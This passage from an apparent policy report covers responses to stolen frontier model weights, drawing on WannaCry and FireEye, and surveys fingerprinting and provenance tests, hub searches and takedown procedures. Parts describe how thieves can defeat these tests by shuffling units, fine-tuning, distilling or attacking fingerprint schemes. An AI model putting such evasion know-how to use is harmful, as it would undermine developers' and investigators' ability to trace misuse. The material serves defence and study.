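The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft, but when it did so is not public. Goodin notes in *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft* that Microsoft cancelled its February patch release without much explanation. Microsoft released the fix on March 14, as it recounts in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017).

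The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14, according to CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017). Microsoft checked the published tools the same day. Its *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) lists nine that exploited flaws Microsoft had already fixed, including EternalBlue, and three that did not work on supported versions of Microsoft's software. The response had gone well up to this point, because owners of supported machines had had a month to install the patch before EternalBlue became public.

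On May 12, 59 days after the patch, criminals released WannaCry, a program that spread between computers using EternalBlue and locked their files for ransom. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. That evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the program, which stopped it from locking more machines.

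NHS Digital, the NHS's technology body, had issued critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to patch. But the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had done so, and NHS Digital could not force them to. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available.

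Critics also blamed the NSA for staying quiet in public. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, complained that no senior official had told the world how serious the flaw was. The Department of Homeland Security did run what an official called an "aggressive awareness campaign" after the patch came out, according to Fortune (2017). A busy hospital could still easily have mistaken the patch for a routine update. After a weight theft, the public statement should explain why a particular patch is urgent, and the agency that sends the alert should ask each organisation to confirm that it has installed the patch.

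Some organisations cannot patch quickly because a patch might stop an old scanner or factory controller from working. The National Audit Office found that better management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected even unpatched NHS organisations from WannaCry. An alert should include a stopgap like this wherever one exists.

Software makers should also release fixes for old versions early. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) accompanied emergency patches for Windows XP and other unsupported systems. The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* (2017) reported that the XP fix had existed since February.

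Commey's model of early access for defenders can show how much slow patching hurts defenders. In the model, early access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they deploy their protections before adversaries get a comparable ability and before the public does. Defenders finish deploying at a rate of μ per year, so the chance that a given defender has finished by time t is 1 − e^(−μt). After a theft, the first of these two deadlines is the day the thief's copy starts working.

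Suppose this takes six weeks, and defenders need three months on average, so μ is 4. About 37% of them will be ready in time. If they need only one month on average, 75% will be. By six months, when an open-weight model might match the stolen one at hacking, 86% of the slower defenders and almost 100% of the faster ones will be ready. These figures hold only if defenders start on the day of the theft. If the developer takes two weeks to discover it, the 37% falls to about 26%.

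A developer whose model weights are stolen also lacks an advantage the NSA had in 2017. The agency knew which flaw its stolen tool exploited, so Microsoft could fix it. The developer has to discover which flaws its model can find, and may never have a complete list.

### FireEye's countermeasures

In 2020, hackers stole tools that FireEye, an American security company, used to imitate attackers and test its customers' defences. In late November, an alert showed that someone had registered a second phone to receive an employee's login codes. The employee had not registered it. Mandia (2021) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that more than 100 staff worked on the investigation and concluded that a state with top-tier abilities was responsible.

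FireEye disclosed the theft on December 8. It did not know whether the thief would use the tools, publish them or do neither, and it prepared for all three. In the announcement, covered by SiliconANGLE's *Suspected state-sponsored attackers hack FireEye and steal security testing tools* (2020), Mandia spoke of more than 300 countermeasures. By February 2021, he put the total at more than 500. Most were detection rules that common security programs, including free ones, could load to recognise the tools' files or network traffic. FireEye (2020) also published a list of the flaws the tools exploited, so that defenders would know what to patch.

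The US government passed on the warning in CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), which directed readers to the countermeasures. Organisations that had never heard of the stolen tools could then start looking for them immediately.

The list of flaws was especially useful because an administrator with time for only a few patches could remove nearly all of the risk from these tools. Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners, found 7.5 million cases among its 15,700 customers in which a machine was open to one of the tools. Eight flaws caused 99.84% of the cases, and five, including one from 2016, caused over 99% (Paturi, 2021, *Unpacking the CVEs in the FireEye Breach*).

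By February 2021, Mandia had seen no evidence that any attacker had used FireEye's stolen tools. This is only weak evidence that the countermeasures worked, because a capable state had little need for tools that relied on known methods and contained no zero-days. The NSA's tools were probably more useful to attackers, and *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020) cites a cost of more than $10 billion for the attacks that used them.

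Detection rules like FireEye's would also be harder to write for a stolen model. FireEye had a fixed set of tools and could write a rule for each, but a model can write a new program for every target, so rules that look for particular files would soon become useless. Rules based on behaviour, such as an alarm when one account tries hundreds of different commands within minutes, may last longer. Repairing a flaw is better still, because it stops every attack that depends on that flaw.

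### Why biology is slower

Most biological defences have to be in place before the theft because they depend on laboratories, factories and hospitals, whereas a software company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight.

Searching for weaknesses is also more dangerous in biology than in software, because a list of ways to make a disease worse stays dangerous for years, while software flaws become harmless once everyone has patched them. The developer should test which stages of weapons work the model helps with, without producing new designs. It should give the results to a few government specialists with security clearances, who can decide which existing barriers need strengthening.

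One barrier is the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. After a theft, governments could ask them to check new customers more strictly, which might take only days. Improving the screening software takes longer. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI design tools could rewrite toxin sequences so that screening software missed many of them. They had spent months working privately with the software's makers on a fix, and the updated software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. Screening also fails if a buyer can find a supplier that doesn't screen.

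Detection is the next barrier. Public health laboratories can look for unusual genetic material in sewage and patient samples, but a new programme needs equipment, trained staff and an agreed procedure for responding to a suspicious result. Vaccines take even longer. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Masks, clean indoor air and stocks of protective equipment are useful sooner because they work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified.

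Biological attacks also take longer to prepare. A hacking campaign can begin on the day the stolen copy starts running, but someone who wants a biological weapon still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill. For most attackers this probably means months of work, during which the police may notice them. A state with an existing weapons programme could move faster, though it also has less to gain from the model.

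### Whether to loosen restrictions for defenders

The developer's safeguards may hinder defenders who try to use its service. When commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs, its staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model on their own machines also kept stolen credentials and the attacker's data from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, but it did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards.

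Refusals on the developer's service usually remain useful after a theft because, unless the stolen copy has spread, less capable criminals can still reach the model only through that service. Publishing the weights would be a mistake for the same reason. Some defenders might argue for removing the refusals because the thief already has the model without safeguards, but doing so would usually help these other criminals as well as honest users.

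Commey describes a model's default safeguards using f, the share of defensive value they block, and δ, the share of opportunistic misuse they prevent. D is the harm that defenders could avert with an unrestricted model, and M is the harm that opportunists could do with it. Removing the safeguards helps when f × D is greater than δ × M. If the safeguards block 20% of defensive work and prevent 90% of misuse, removing them helps only when D is more than 4.5 times M.

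The balance differs between tasks. For Hugging Face's log analysis, f was close to 1, and explaining a past attack gives most criminals little help, so the developer can loosen restrictions on this kind of work soon after a theft. Writing a working attack on an unpatched flaw is much riskier, and the developer should allow it only for vetted users with a clear need. If the weights have leaked publicly and hosting companies already offer an unrestricted copy, M becomes smaller, because the developer's service adds little to what criminals can get elsewhere. It may then make sense to loosen restrictions more widely.

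### Vetted access in 2026

Anthropic has tried several ways of helping defenders without giving everyone an unrestricted model. They differ mainly in whom they reach and how much the recipients can do. (OpenAI has its own programme, Daybreak, which also pays for the search for flaws.)

| Scheme | Who it reaches | What they get | Drawback after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 50 organisations at first, with about 150 more announced in June | Mythos models | Few organisations, and selection takes time |
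| Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals with a legitimate purpose | Anthropic's models without certain safeguards | More accounts for criminals to steal |
| Claude Security | Enterprise customers | Scans of their own code and proposed repairs | Leaves out most volunteers |
| OSS Scanner | Open-source projects that qualify and opt in | Free reports on flaws | Maintainers have to check the reports |

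Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that new Glasswing members had to meet security requirements. This is sensible because a defender with poor security can let an attacker in, as the Mythos Preview contractors with the borrowed key showed. But the requirements may also exclude small hospitals and water companies, which need help most. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic merged Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program into three levels of access in October. Graded access suits a response to theft better than a single list of members, because the developer can quickly admit many organisations to a lower level and take longer over the few that need the full model.

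OSS Scanner, launched on October 8, avoids the problem of stolen accounts because Anthropic runs the model and sends out only the results. But nobody reviews the reports before they go out. According to VulnCheck, curl rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received because they did not describe vulnerabilities. After a theft, a developer could use the same arrangement but have engineers check the findings before sending them. For organisations that lack security staff, a tested patch is more useful than access to a powerful model.

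A government can also cut off vetted access suddenly. On June 12, 2026, the US government, citing national security, barred anyone who was not an American national from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. Anthropic began restoring Mythos to some American organisations on June 26, and the government lifted the restrictions on June 30. A theft could easily prompt a similar order, just when foreign hospitals and software maintainers need the model to find their own security flaws. Developers should agree with their government beforehand on which foreign defenders will keep access, and have scan results and draft patches ready to send to the rest.

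## Tests that identify a stolen model

To find a stolen model, or to prove that somebody else's model came from it, the developer needs a test that still works after the thief has altered the model. The choice of test depends on whether investigators can examine the weights. They can if the police seize a server or someone uploads the files to a model hub. If they find only a suspicious chatbot or API, all they can do is send it prompts and read the answers.

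Tests for a stolen model rely on a fingerprint, a property of the weights or behaviour that identifies a model or its descendants. Some fingerprints arise by accident during training, and developers plant others on purpose. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a good fingerprint should survive changes such as fine-tuning and compression, and should not match an unrelated model, even one with the same architecture.

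### Exact copies

The simplest test compares the checksums of the developer's weight files with those of the files investigators have found. At two gigabytes per second, calculating the checksums for two terabytes of files takes about 17 minutes. Different files practically never produce the same checksum, so a match is conclusive.

A checksum mismatch is very weak evidence that a model wasn't stolen, because changing a single weight out of two trillion changes the checksum. So does splitting the files differently, converting them to another format or compressing them.

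The developer can make checksums somewhat more useful by hashing each layer's weights separately, because someone who retrains only a few layers leaves the rest unchanged. It can also run the popular conversion and compression programs on its own copy and record the results, since many people will use the default settings. These measures can detect careless copying, but full fine-tuning changes nearly every layer, so investigators need statistical tests for those cases.

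### Comparing the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses the order of a model's hidden units. Each layer has thousands of these small calculating elements, and swapping two in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. The order depends on the random numbers that training started from, so two models with separate starts would have similar units in the same places only by chance. Fine-tuning changes the units slightly but doesn't reorder them.

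The test tries to reject the null hypothesis that the two sets of weights are statistically independent. They count as independent if the models started from separate random numbers, even if the developers used the same training data or one developer distilled its model from the other's answers.

For each layer, the test works as follows:

1. Take the same table of weights from both models. Each row belongs to one hidden unit.
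2. Measure how similar each row in the first model is to each row in the second.
3. Pair the rows one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Calculate how closely the pairing follows the original order.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation, r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position in one model and its partner's position in the other. Suppose a layer has five units, and the pairing matches them in order except for swapping the third and fourth. Then Σd² is 2 and r is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

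The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent. In that case every order is equally likely, so the distribution of r is known. The test converts r to t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)), and a standard table gives the p-value for t. In the example, t is about 3.6 and the p-value is about 0.02. That would be weak evidence alone, but the test combines the p-values from all the layers. If each of 32 layers had a p-value of 0.02, the combined p-value would be below one in a billion billion.

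In a slower version of the test that is easier to follow, the investigator shuffles one model's units 99 times and measures the distance between the two models' weights after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the original order is one more random order, so it has a 1% chance of giving the smallest of the 100 distances. If it does give the smallest, the p-value is 0.01.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama. It identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One related model, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of Llama 2's own training. The test also linked a leaked model from the French company Mistral to Llama 2. It correctly found no link between two models that the team trained on the same data from different random starts.

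A thief can defeat this version by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, since shuffling doesn't change the model's answers. In most current designs, though, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle has to move both together. The team therefore built a second version that pairs the two models' units twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. If the models are related, the pairings agree however the thief shuffled the units.

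This version also works on models of different sizes, and it can identify which layers of a large model somebody reused in a smaller one. It still found the connection when the team replaced individual layers with wider ones trained from scratch to imitate the originals. However, nobody has proved that its p-values are exact. On 141 unrelated pairs they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be, but 141 pairs are too few to establish a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

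A positive result also does not show how two models are related. One may derive from the other, or both may derive from a third. If the developer built its model on a public one, models that others legitimately built on it will match too. The developer would then have to test whether the suspected copy shares the changes the developer made to the public model.

Newer methods use other properties of the weights. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the singular values of certain weight tables, which stay the same when someone reorders the rows or columns. Investigators can calculate them without running the model, which helps if they have seized a very large model and have few chips. *AttnDiff* (2026) runs both models on the same pairs of prompts and compares how each model's attention shifts between the two prompts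 in a pair. Attention is the mechanism that determines which earlier words matter.

### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 14B. The group measured the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer and compared how it changed across the layers of each model. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two patterns and concluded that Huawei had continued training Qwen instead of training a model from scratch. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a method for tracing a model's ancestry from samples of its weights, cites HonestAGI's paper as earlier work.

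Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this, saying it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and had respected the licences of the open-source code it used. Critics of the paper said the same measure also gave high correlations for pairs of models that nobody suspected of being related.

That objection is serious, because 0.927 measures similarity and is not a p-value. If the spread of the weights usually grows from early layers to late ones, even unrelated models will correlate strongly. To interpret the figure, HonestAGI needed to show how often pairs known to be unrelated scored as high. The test by Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem by shuffling the units to show what chance alone would produce.

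Both models' weights were public, so anyone could repeat the calculation. After a theft, the suspect may refuse to hand over its weights, and the developer will not want to publish its own. A neutral laboratory could examine both sets in private. An accused company that trained its own model can also help its case by showing saved versions from early in training, which are hard to fake.

### Secret prompts

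If investigators cannot see the weights, the most direct test uses secret prompts. Before the theft, the developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to each prompt, and afterward checks whether a suspicious service gives the same answers.

The answers must be rare enough that other models seldom give them, but natural enough that learning them does not damage the model. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) used the openings of ordinary English sentences as prompts. For each prompt, they ranked the possible next tokens by probability, excluded the most likely ones, which together made up 80% of the total, and picked one of the next three at random as the secret answer. To limit damage to the model, they mixed ordinary text into the training data and repeatedly pulled the weights back towards their original values.

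Researchers used this method to plant 24,576 prompts in an 8-billion-weight version of Llama without much loss of ability. An earlier method that paired natural prompts with completely random answers did noticeable damage after 256 prompts. Investigators need a large supply because each prompt may work only once. Whoever runs the suspicious service can record the investigators' questions and block them afterward.

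Nasery and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on a common set of instructions, and more than 60% of the 8,192 planted prompts still worked. They also tested merging, which combines two models by averaging their weights. About 61% of 1,024 prompts still worked when the marked model made up half of the mixture, and about 10% when it made up a fifth. Putting fixed instructions before every user's request cut detection from 99% to 55%, but training the model with such instructions beforehand restored detection to 98.5%.

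A developer that runs its model at several sites could plant a different set of prompts in each site's copy. The stolen model's answers to those prompts would show which copy the thief took and could help investigators find out how the intruder got in.

Watermarks in a model's text are less useful for identifying a stolen copy. Developers usually add them with software that slightly changes the model's word choices, so the watermark won't appear if a thief runs the weights with other software. A developer can train a model to produce watermarked text without that software, but fine-tuning tends to remove this ability.

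### How many matches are enough

Suppose the developer gives a suspect model 20 secret prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each one. The probability of exactly k matches is C(20, k) × 0.001^k × 0.999^(20−k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 20. The probability of exactly five matches is about 1.5 in 100 billion.

That is overwhelming evidence against a single suspect. But in a search of a whole model hub, even a rare coincidence will happen somewhere. The table assumes that the developer tests 2 million unrelated models.

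| Matches required | Chance for one unrelated model | Expected false alarms | Expected false alarms if each match has a 1.4% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1.9 in 10,000 | 375 | 63,000 |
| 3 or more | 1.1 in a million | 2 | 5,200 |
| 4 or more | 4.8 in a billion | 0.01 | 310 |
| 5 or more | 1.5 in 100 billion | 0.00003 | 14 |

The last column shows how much the expected number of false alarms depends on the chance of a single match. In the experiment by Nasery and colleagues, the original model, without planted prompts, gave the secret answer with an average probability of 1.4%. Unrelated models may well do so less often, but a developer should measure this rather than assume 1 in 1,000. At 1.4%, the developer would have to require seven matches to bring the expected number of false alarms down to about 0.01.

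The calculation also assumes that the matches are independent, which is doubtful. Several prompts may be about similar subjects, so a model that matches one by chance is more likely to match the others. Many models on a hub are also variants of a few popular ones, so if a popular model matches by chance, thousands of its variants may match too. The average could still be 375 false alarms, but the developer might see almost none in one search and several thousand in another.

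The paper also proves a more cautious limit on the false-alarm rate, which covers any model made without knowledge of the secret choices. Since the team picked each answer at random from three candidates, such a model has at most a one in three chance of matching the answer to any prompt. With M prompts and m required matches, the false-alarm rate is at most exp(−(2/M)(m − M/3)²). The limit is about 2 in 100 million for 20 matches out of 20, and below 1 in 10^61 for 600 out of 1,000. Testing more prompts is therefore more useful than settling the exact chance of a match.

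More prompts also help find altered copies. If 60% of the planted prompts survive, a test with 20 prompts will give five or more matches about 99.97% of the time. If only 10% survive, that falls to about 4%. With 200 prompts and 10% survival, the developer can expect about 20 matches. An unrelated model would average 0.2 matches if each prompt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching.

It makes sense to search a hub in two stages. The developer can start with 20 prompts, keep every model that matches at least twice, and then test those few hundred models with a fresh set of prompts. It should not contact the police or a model's owner based on the first stage alone.

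### Comparing ordinary answers

A developer that planted no identifying marker in its model can compare the model's ordinary answers with the suspect's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that helps customers check whether an API runs the model it advertises. The test collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the API, and as many from a trusted copy. It then checks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source. With the false positive rate set at 5%, it detected changes such as compression in a median of 77.4% of trials. When applied to 31 commercial services for Llama models in the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than $1.

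The test is now mainly useful for recognising an unaltered copy. If it finds no difference between a suspicious service and the stolen model, the service is probably running that model or a very close relative, because the test nearly always separated models from different families. The service could still be running a stolen copy if the test finds a difference, since light fine-tuning is enough to change the result. For services that limit the number of requests, *DiFR* (2025) describes a later test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service and about 100 from the developer's own copy.

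To recognise altered copies, investigators have to test whether the suspect is unusually similar to the stolen model, rather than identical to it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives both models the same random prompts and counts how often their next tokens match. The test also compares the suspect with a set of control models that cannot be its ancestors. The suspect counts as a descendant only if it agrees with the stolen model significantly more often than with every control.

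Suppose that, on 3,000 prompts, the suspect agrees with the stolen model 50% of the time and with the closest control 42% of the time. The difference is about 6.2 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. But it could also arise without theft if the two developers used much of the same training data or if the controls were poorly chosen.

Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. Results were similar with only 500 prompts when these were the ones on which unrelated models disagreed most. With more random prompts, the test found more descendants but also raised more false alarms, because it began to detect similarities unrelated to descent. With only four randomly chosen control models, fewer than 10% of the reported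 relationships in the more varied group of models were real.

Even 90–95% would be far too optimistic for a hub search. Most of the models in the study did derive from one of the candidates, whereas almost none of the models on a hub will derive from the stolen one. At the same error rate, almost all the models a hub search flagged would be false positives.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compared two Pythia models that researchers had trained separately on nearly the same text. The two models agreed on about 80% of answers, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned version on 77%. The method of Nikolić and colleagues gave a p-value of about 1 in 100,000 for the separate models and would have wrongly classified them as related. AI companies train on much of the same public text, so a developer should not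 accuse a rival on this kind of evidence alone.

*Stemma* (2026) also needs only text from the suspect model. It designs the test prompts using the developer's full access to its own model, including the probability of each possible next token. This suits a theft, but the method assumes that whoever runs the suspect model does not recognise the prompts and change the answers.

### Traces of the training order

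Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a test for whether one model was derived from another, designed so that similar training data doesn't cause a false positive. It relies on models memorizing text they saw late in training slightly better than text they saw early. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so a model trained separately shouldn't reflect the same order, even if its developer used exactly the same documents.

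The developer takes a large random sample of training passages and records when its own model trained on each one. It then measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each passage. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so it subtracts the result for a similar but unrelated model. If the adjusted probabilities tend to be higher for later passages, the suspect derives from the developer's model. The correlation between training order and adjusted probability is usually only 0.001 to 0.1, but it becomes unmistakable with enough passages. The p-value is exact as long as the developer shuffled the training data.

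The team tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose developers published the order of their training data. The p-value was at most 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. In the three clearest failures, the fine-tuning that hid a small model's origin had also made it much worse at predicting ordinary text. Larger models carried a stronger trace, which is encouraging for frontier models, although these are far larger than any in the study.

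The test needs a lot of queries, and the risk of being noticed is a bigger problem than the cost. The team estimated that 64 million tokens of training text would typically bring the p-value below 1 in 1,000. This would involve 56 million answers of one token each and cost about $179 at the May 2025 prices of one of OpenAI's cheaper models. At 100 requests per second, the queries would take more than six days, and any attentive operator would notice them. The measurements are rougher if a service returns only text, without probabilities, but in one experiment with 3 million passages, a single answer to each still gave a p-value of 1.6 in 10,000.

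Kuditipudi and colleagues also looked for the trace without access to the suspect model, using only text it had written, such as posts from a propaganda account. Searching the text for phrases from the training data required several hundred thousand tokens. A second method needed only a few hundred. It repeats the last part of the original model's training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than it fits the retrained versions.

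This would be expensive for a frontier model. If training cost $100 million, repeating the last 1% of it twice would cost about $2 million. The method also became unreliable after fine-tuning on about 1% as much data as the original training used. It is most useful when the model has not been released, because text from a stolen copy looks just like text that customers generate with the same model.

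### What a match proves

A suspicious service can also match because it is secretly passing its users' requests to the developer's API. This may break the developer's terms, but it isn't evidence of stolen weights. The developer can check by sending the service a prompt containing a random string and searching its own logs for that string. If the string turns up, the service is a reseller. If it doesn't, the service could still be a reseller that rewords requests or uses the model through a cloud company whose logs the developer can't see.

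The table shows how well each test still works after common changes to a model. Few of the studies tested compression or distillation directly, so the entries in those columns are partly inferred from how the tests work.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Compression | Merging | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums | Fail | Fail, unless the developer recorded that format | Fail | Fail |
| Weight comparison | Works, even after long training | Should work, since rounding leaves the units in place | Probably works if the stolen model is a large part of the mixture | Fails |
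| Secret prompts | Most survive | Most probably survive | Depends on the stolen model's share | Mostly fail |
| Agreement of answers | Usually works | Probably works | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Training order | Usually works | Probably works | Works for averages of fine-tuned versions | Probably fails |

Distillation is the biggest gap in these tests, because the new model would contain none of the original weights. Distilling takes much more work than fine-tuning and may produce a less capable model, so most thieves probably would not bother. But a state laboratory that wanted to sell a model openly might.

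Thieves can also attack the tests. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, completely defeated eight of the ten schemes they attacked while keeping the model useful. All ten relied on the suspect model's answers. Investigators should therefore treat a clear match as strong evidence, but a failure to match as weak evidence of innocence, especially if the suspect had the skill to steal the weights.

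### What to prepare before a theft

After a theft, the developer can still use its own copy to develop a weight comparison or choose test prompts, but it cannot plant anything in the stolen copy. As *AttnDiff* points out, planted fingerprints therefore cannot identify a version stolen before the developer added them. A thief may take an early version, so the developer should plant fingerprints in the base model and the helpful-only version as well as in the one it sells. *KinGuard* (2026) is an alternative to fingerprints that use short prompts and answers. It gives the suspect model the opening of a text and compares the model's continuation with the correct one.

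Developers should store the list of secret prompts far from the weights, because an intruder who finds both can train the model to stop giving the identifying answers. Developers also need to keep the records of the training order, which is easy to overlook because nobody needs them for anything else once a model is finished.

The developer should then run every test on unrelated models, on its own older models, and on copies of its current model that it has fine-tuned, compressed and merged. This gives it measured error rates to show a court or government. The older models are particularly important because they share training data with the stolen one and are the most likely to cause a false alarm.

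Finally, the developer needs to show that it did not invent the test after seeing the suspect model's answers. Before any theft, it can hash the prompts and expected answers in small batches and deposit the hashes with an outside party. In a dispute, it reveals one batch to a neutral examiner, who can check it against the deposited hash and query the suspect model without the developer present. The other batches stay secret for use on the next suspect model.

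## Searching model hubs and removing copies

Someone could upload the complete stolen weights to a model hub, or post a compressed or merged version under another name. They could also share the files as a torrent, which passes them between downloaders' computers without a central server. A company could instead run the model behind a cheap chatbot or API without saying which model it is, in which case the files would never appear in public.

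Merged versions are less of a worry for a frontier model than for a small one. Two models must share an architecture for their weights to be averaged, so a closed model trained from scratch has no public counterpart to merge with. Merges become likely only after several people have fine-tuned the leaked copy in different ways.

### Searching three million repositories

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, and scanned them all for malware. If a security blog can scan the whole hub, a frontier developer can too. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million repositories for 2025. If that was the year-end total, the hub has since grown by almost 4,000 repositories a day.

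The developer can start by ruling out repositories that are too small. Even at half a byte per weight, a model with 2 trillion weights fills a terabyte. The model list on Hugging Face has a filter for models with more than 500 billion weights. This step misses files split between accounts or locked in an encrypted archive. According to Hugging Face's *Storage limits*, the site does not limit the size of a repository, but uploads count against the account's storage quota. Anyone who uploads terabytes may therefore have to buy storage, which leaves a payment record.

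The next check is architecture. Files in GGUF, a common format for sharing models, have a table near the start that lists each block of weights and its dimensions. The developer can compare these dimensions with its own model's without reading the weights, and the comparison still works if someone has renamed the model.

Comparing a model's dimensions with those of known models helps find stolen copies hidden among legitimate variants. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report of 151,448 models based on Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones added each day in 2026. A repository that claims to hold a Qwen variant but matches no Qwen model's dimensions deserves a closer look. So does a very large model that comes with its own software, because common free programs may not support a closed model's design.

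Comparing checksums also requires little downloading, since hubs usually store them separately from the files. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) gives a recent example. Hugging Face had disabled the five malicious repositories that Düzgün found, but KIberblick found one of the files on Ollama, another source of downloadable models. It requested only the manifest, which lists a model's files and their checksums, and the checksum matched.

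The same attack shows that a file can easily evade this check. The attacker added a hidden program after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that the software for running models doesn't read. The model still worked normally, but the file's checksum would no longer have matched the original's. The attacker also uploaded the files with harmless instructions and replaced those instructions days later. Investigators should therefore compare blocks of weights as well as whole files, and search a repository again whenever somebody changes it.

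For the remaining candidates, the developer can run its weight comparison on a single layer first. A layer with thousands of hidden units is often enough to rule a model in or out. If a 2-terabyte model has 100 layers, one layer is about 20 gigabytes, and downloading one layer from each of 1,000 candidates takes about 44 hours at one gigabit per second.

The developer should test suspicious services with the secret prompts instead, sending them in small batches from ordinary-looking accounts. The services most worth testing perform better than any open-weight model, cost less than the developer's own API and don't name their model. Hiding the model's name is weak evidence of theft on its own, because AI companies sometimes test unreleased models under code names. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 on the model marketplace OpenRouter as "Quasar Alpha".

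A developer cannot leave the search to the hub. The scans listed in Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* look for malware, dangerous code in one older file format, and passwords and keys that users uploaded by mistake, but not for stolen weights. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes a check of every file at every change, although KIberblick cites other Hugging Face documentation that limits the check to files under 2 gigabytes. Large models usually come in bigger files. The hub's help is still valuable because only its staff can search private repositories.

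News of a theft will also lead people to upload fakes. One attacker Düzgün found had created twelve empty repositories named after models people were expecting, such as "Qwen4-27B". Anyone looking for a famous stolen model would be an easy target for malware, and the developer can reasonably mention this risk in its public warning.

### Evidence and removal requests

Before asking the hub to remove the files, the developer should save the page, account name, upload times, change history, checksums and download count, and start copying the files. The hub holds further evidence, such as the uploader's IP addresses. American authorities can require a company to preserve such records for 90 days while they seek a court order, so the developer should immediately ask the FBI to send the hub a preservation request.

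Hugging Face's removal procedure follows the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains that the law protects a website from liability for its users' copyright infringement if the site follows the law's rules on removal. According to the Hugging Face policy quoted in ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, the copyright owner emails a notice, and Hugging Face checks that it meets the legal requirements, informs the uploader and disables the content. If the uploader files a valid counter-notice, Hugging Face may restore the content unless the owner takes legal action within 14 US business days.

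The policy sets no deadline for the first review, so a developer should arrange an emergency contact at the hub and have its lawyers draft the lawsuit before any theft. The developer should avoid the repository's "Report" button because, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, it opens a public discussion.

ModelScope, Alibaba's model hub, is subject to China's Civil Code, which has a similar procedure. A notice must include preliminary evidence of infringement and the owner's real identity. The site must then promptly forward the notice to the uploader and take necessary measures, which can include deletion. If the uploader objects, the owner has to complain to the authorities or sue within a reasonable time. An American developer will probably need a Chinese law firm to do this quickly, and should choose one beforehand.

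A developer might also ask for removal because the model is dangerous, but this argument is probably less dependable than ownership because hubs apply their rules against dangerous models unevenly. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking in October but left similar models up, including others by the same creator. The company did not explain the difference.

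### Three leaks from 2022 to 2024

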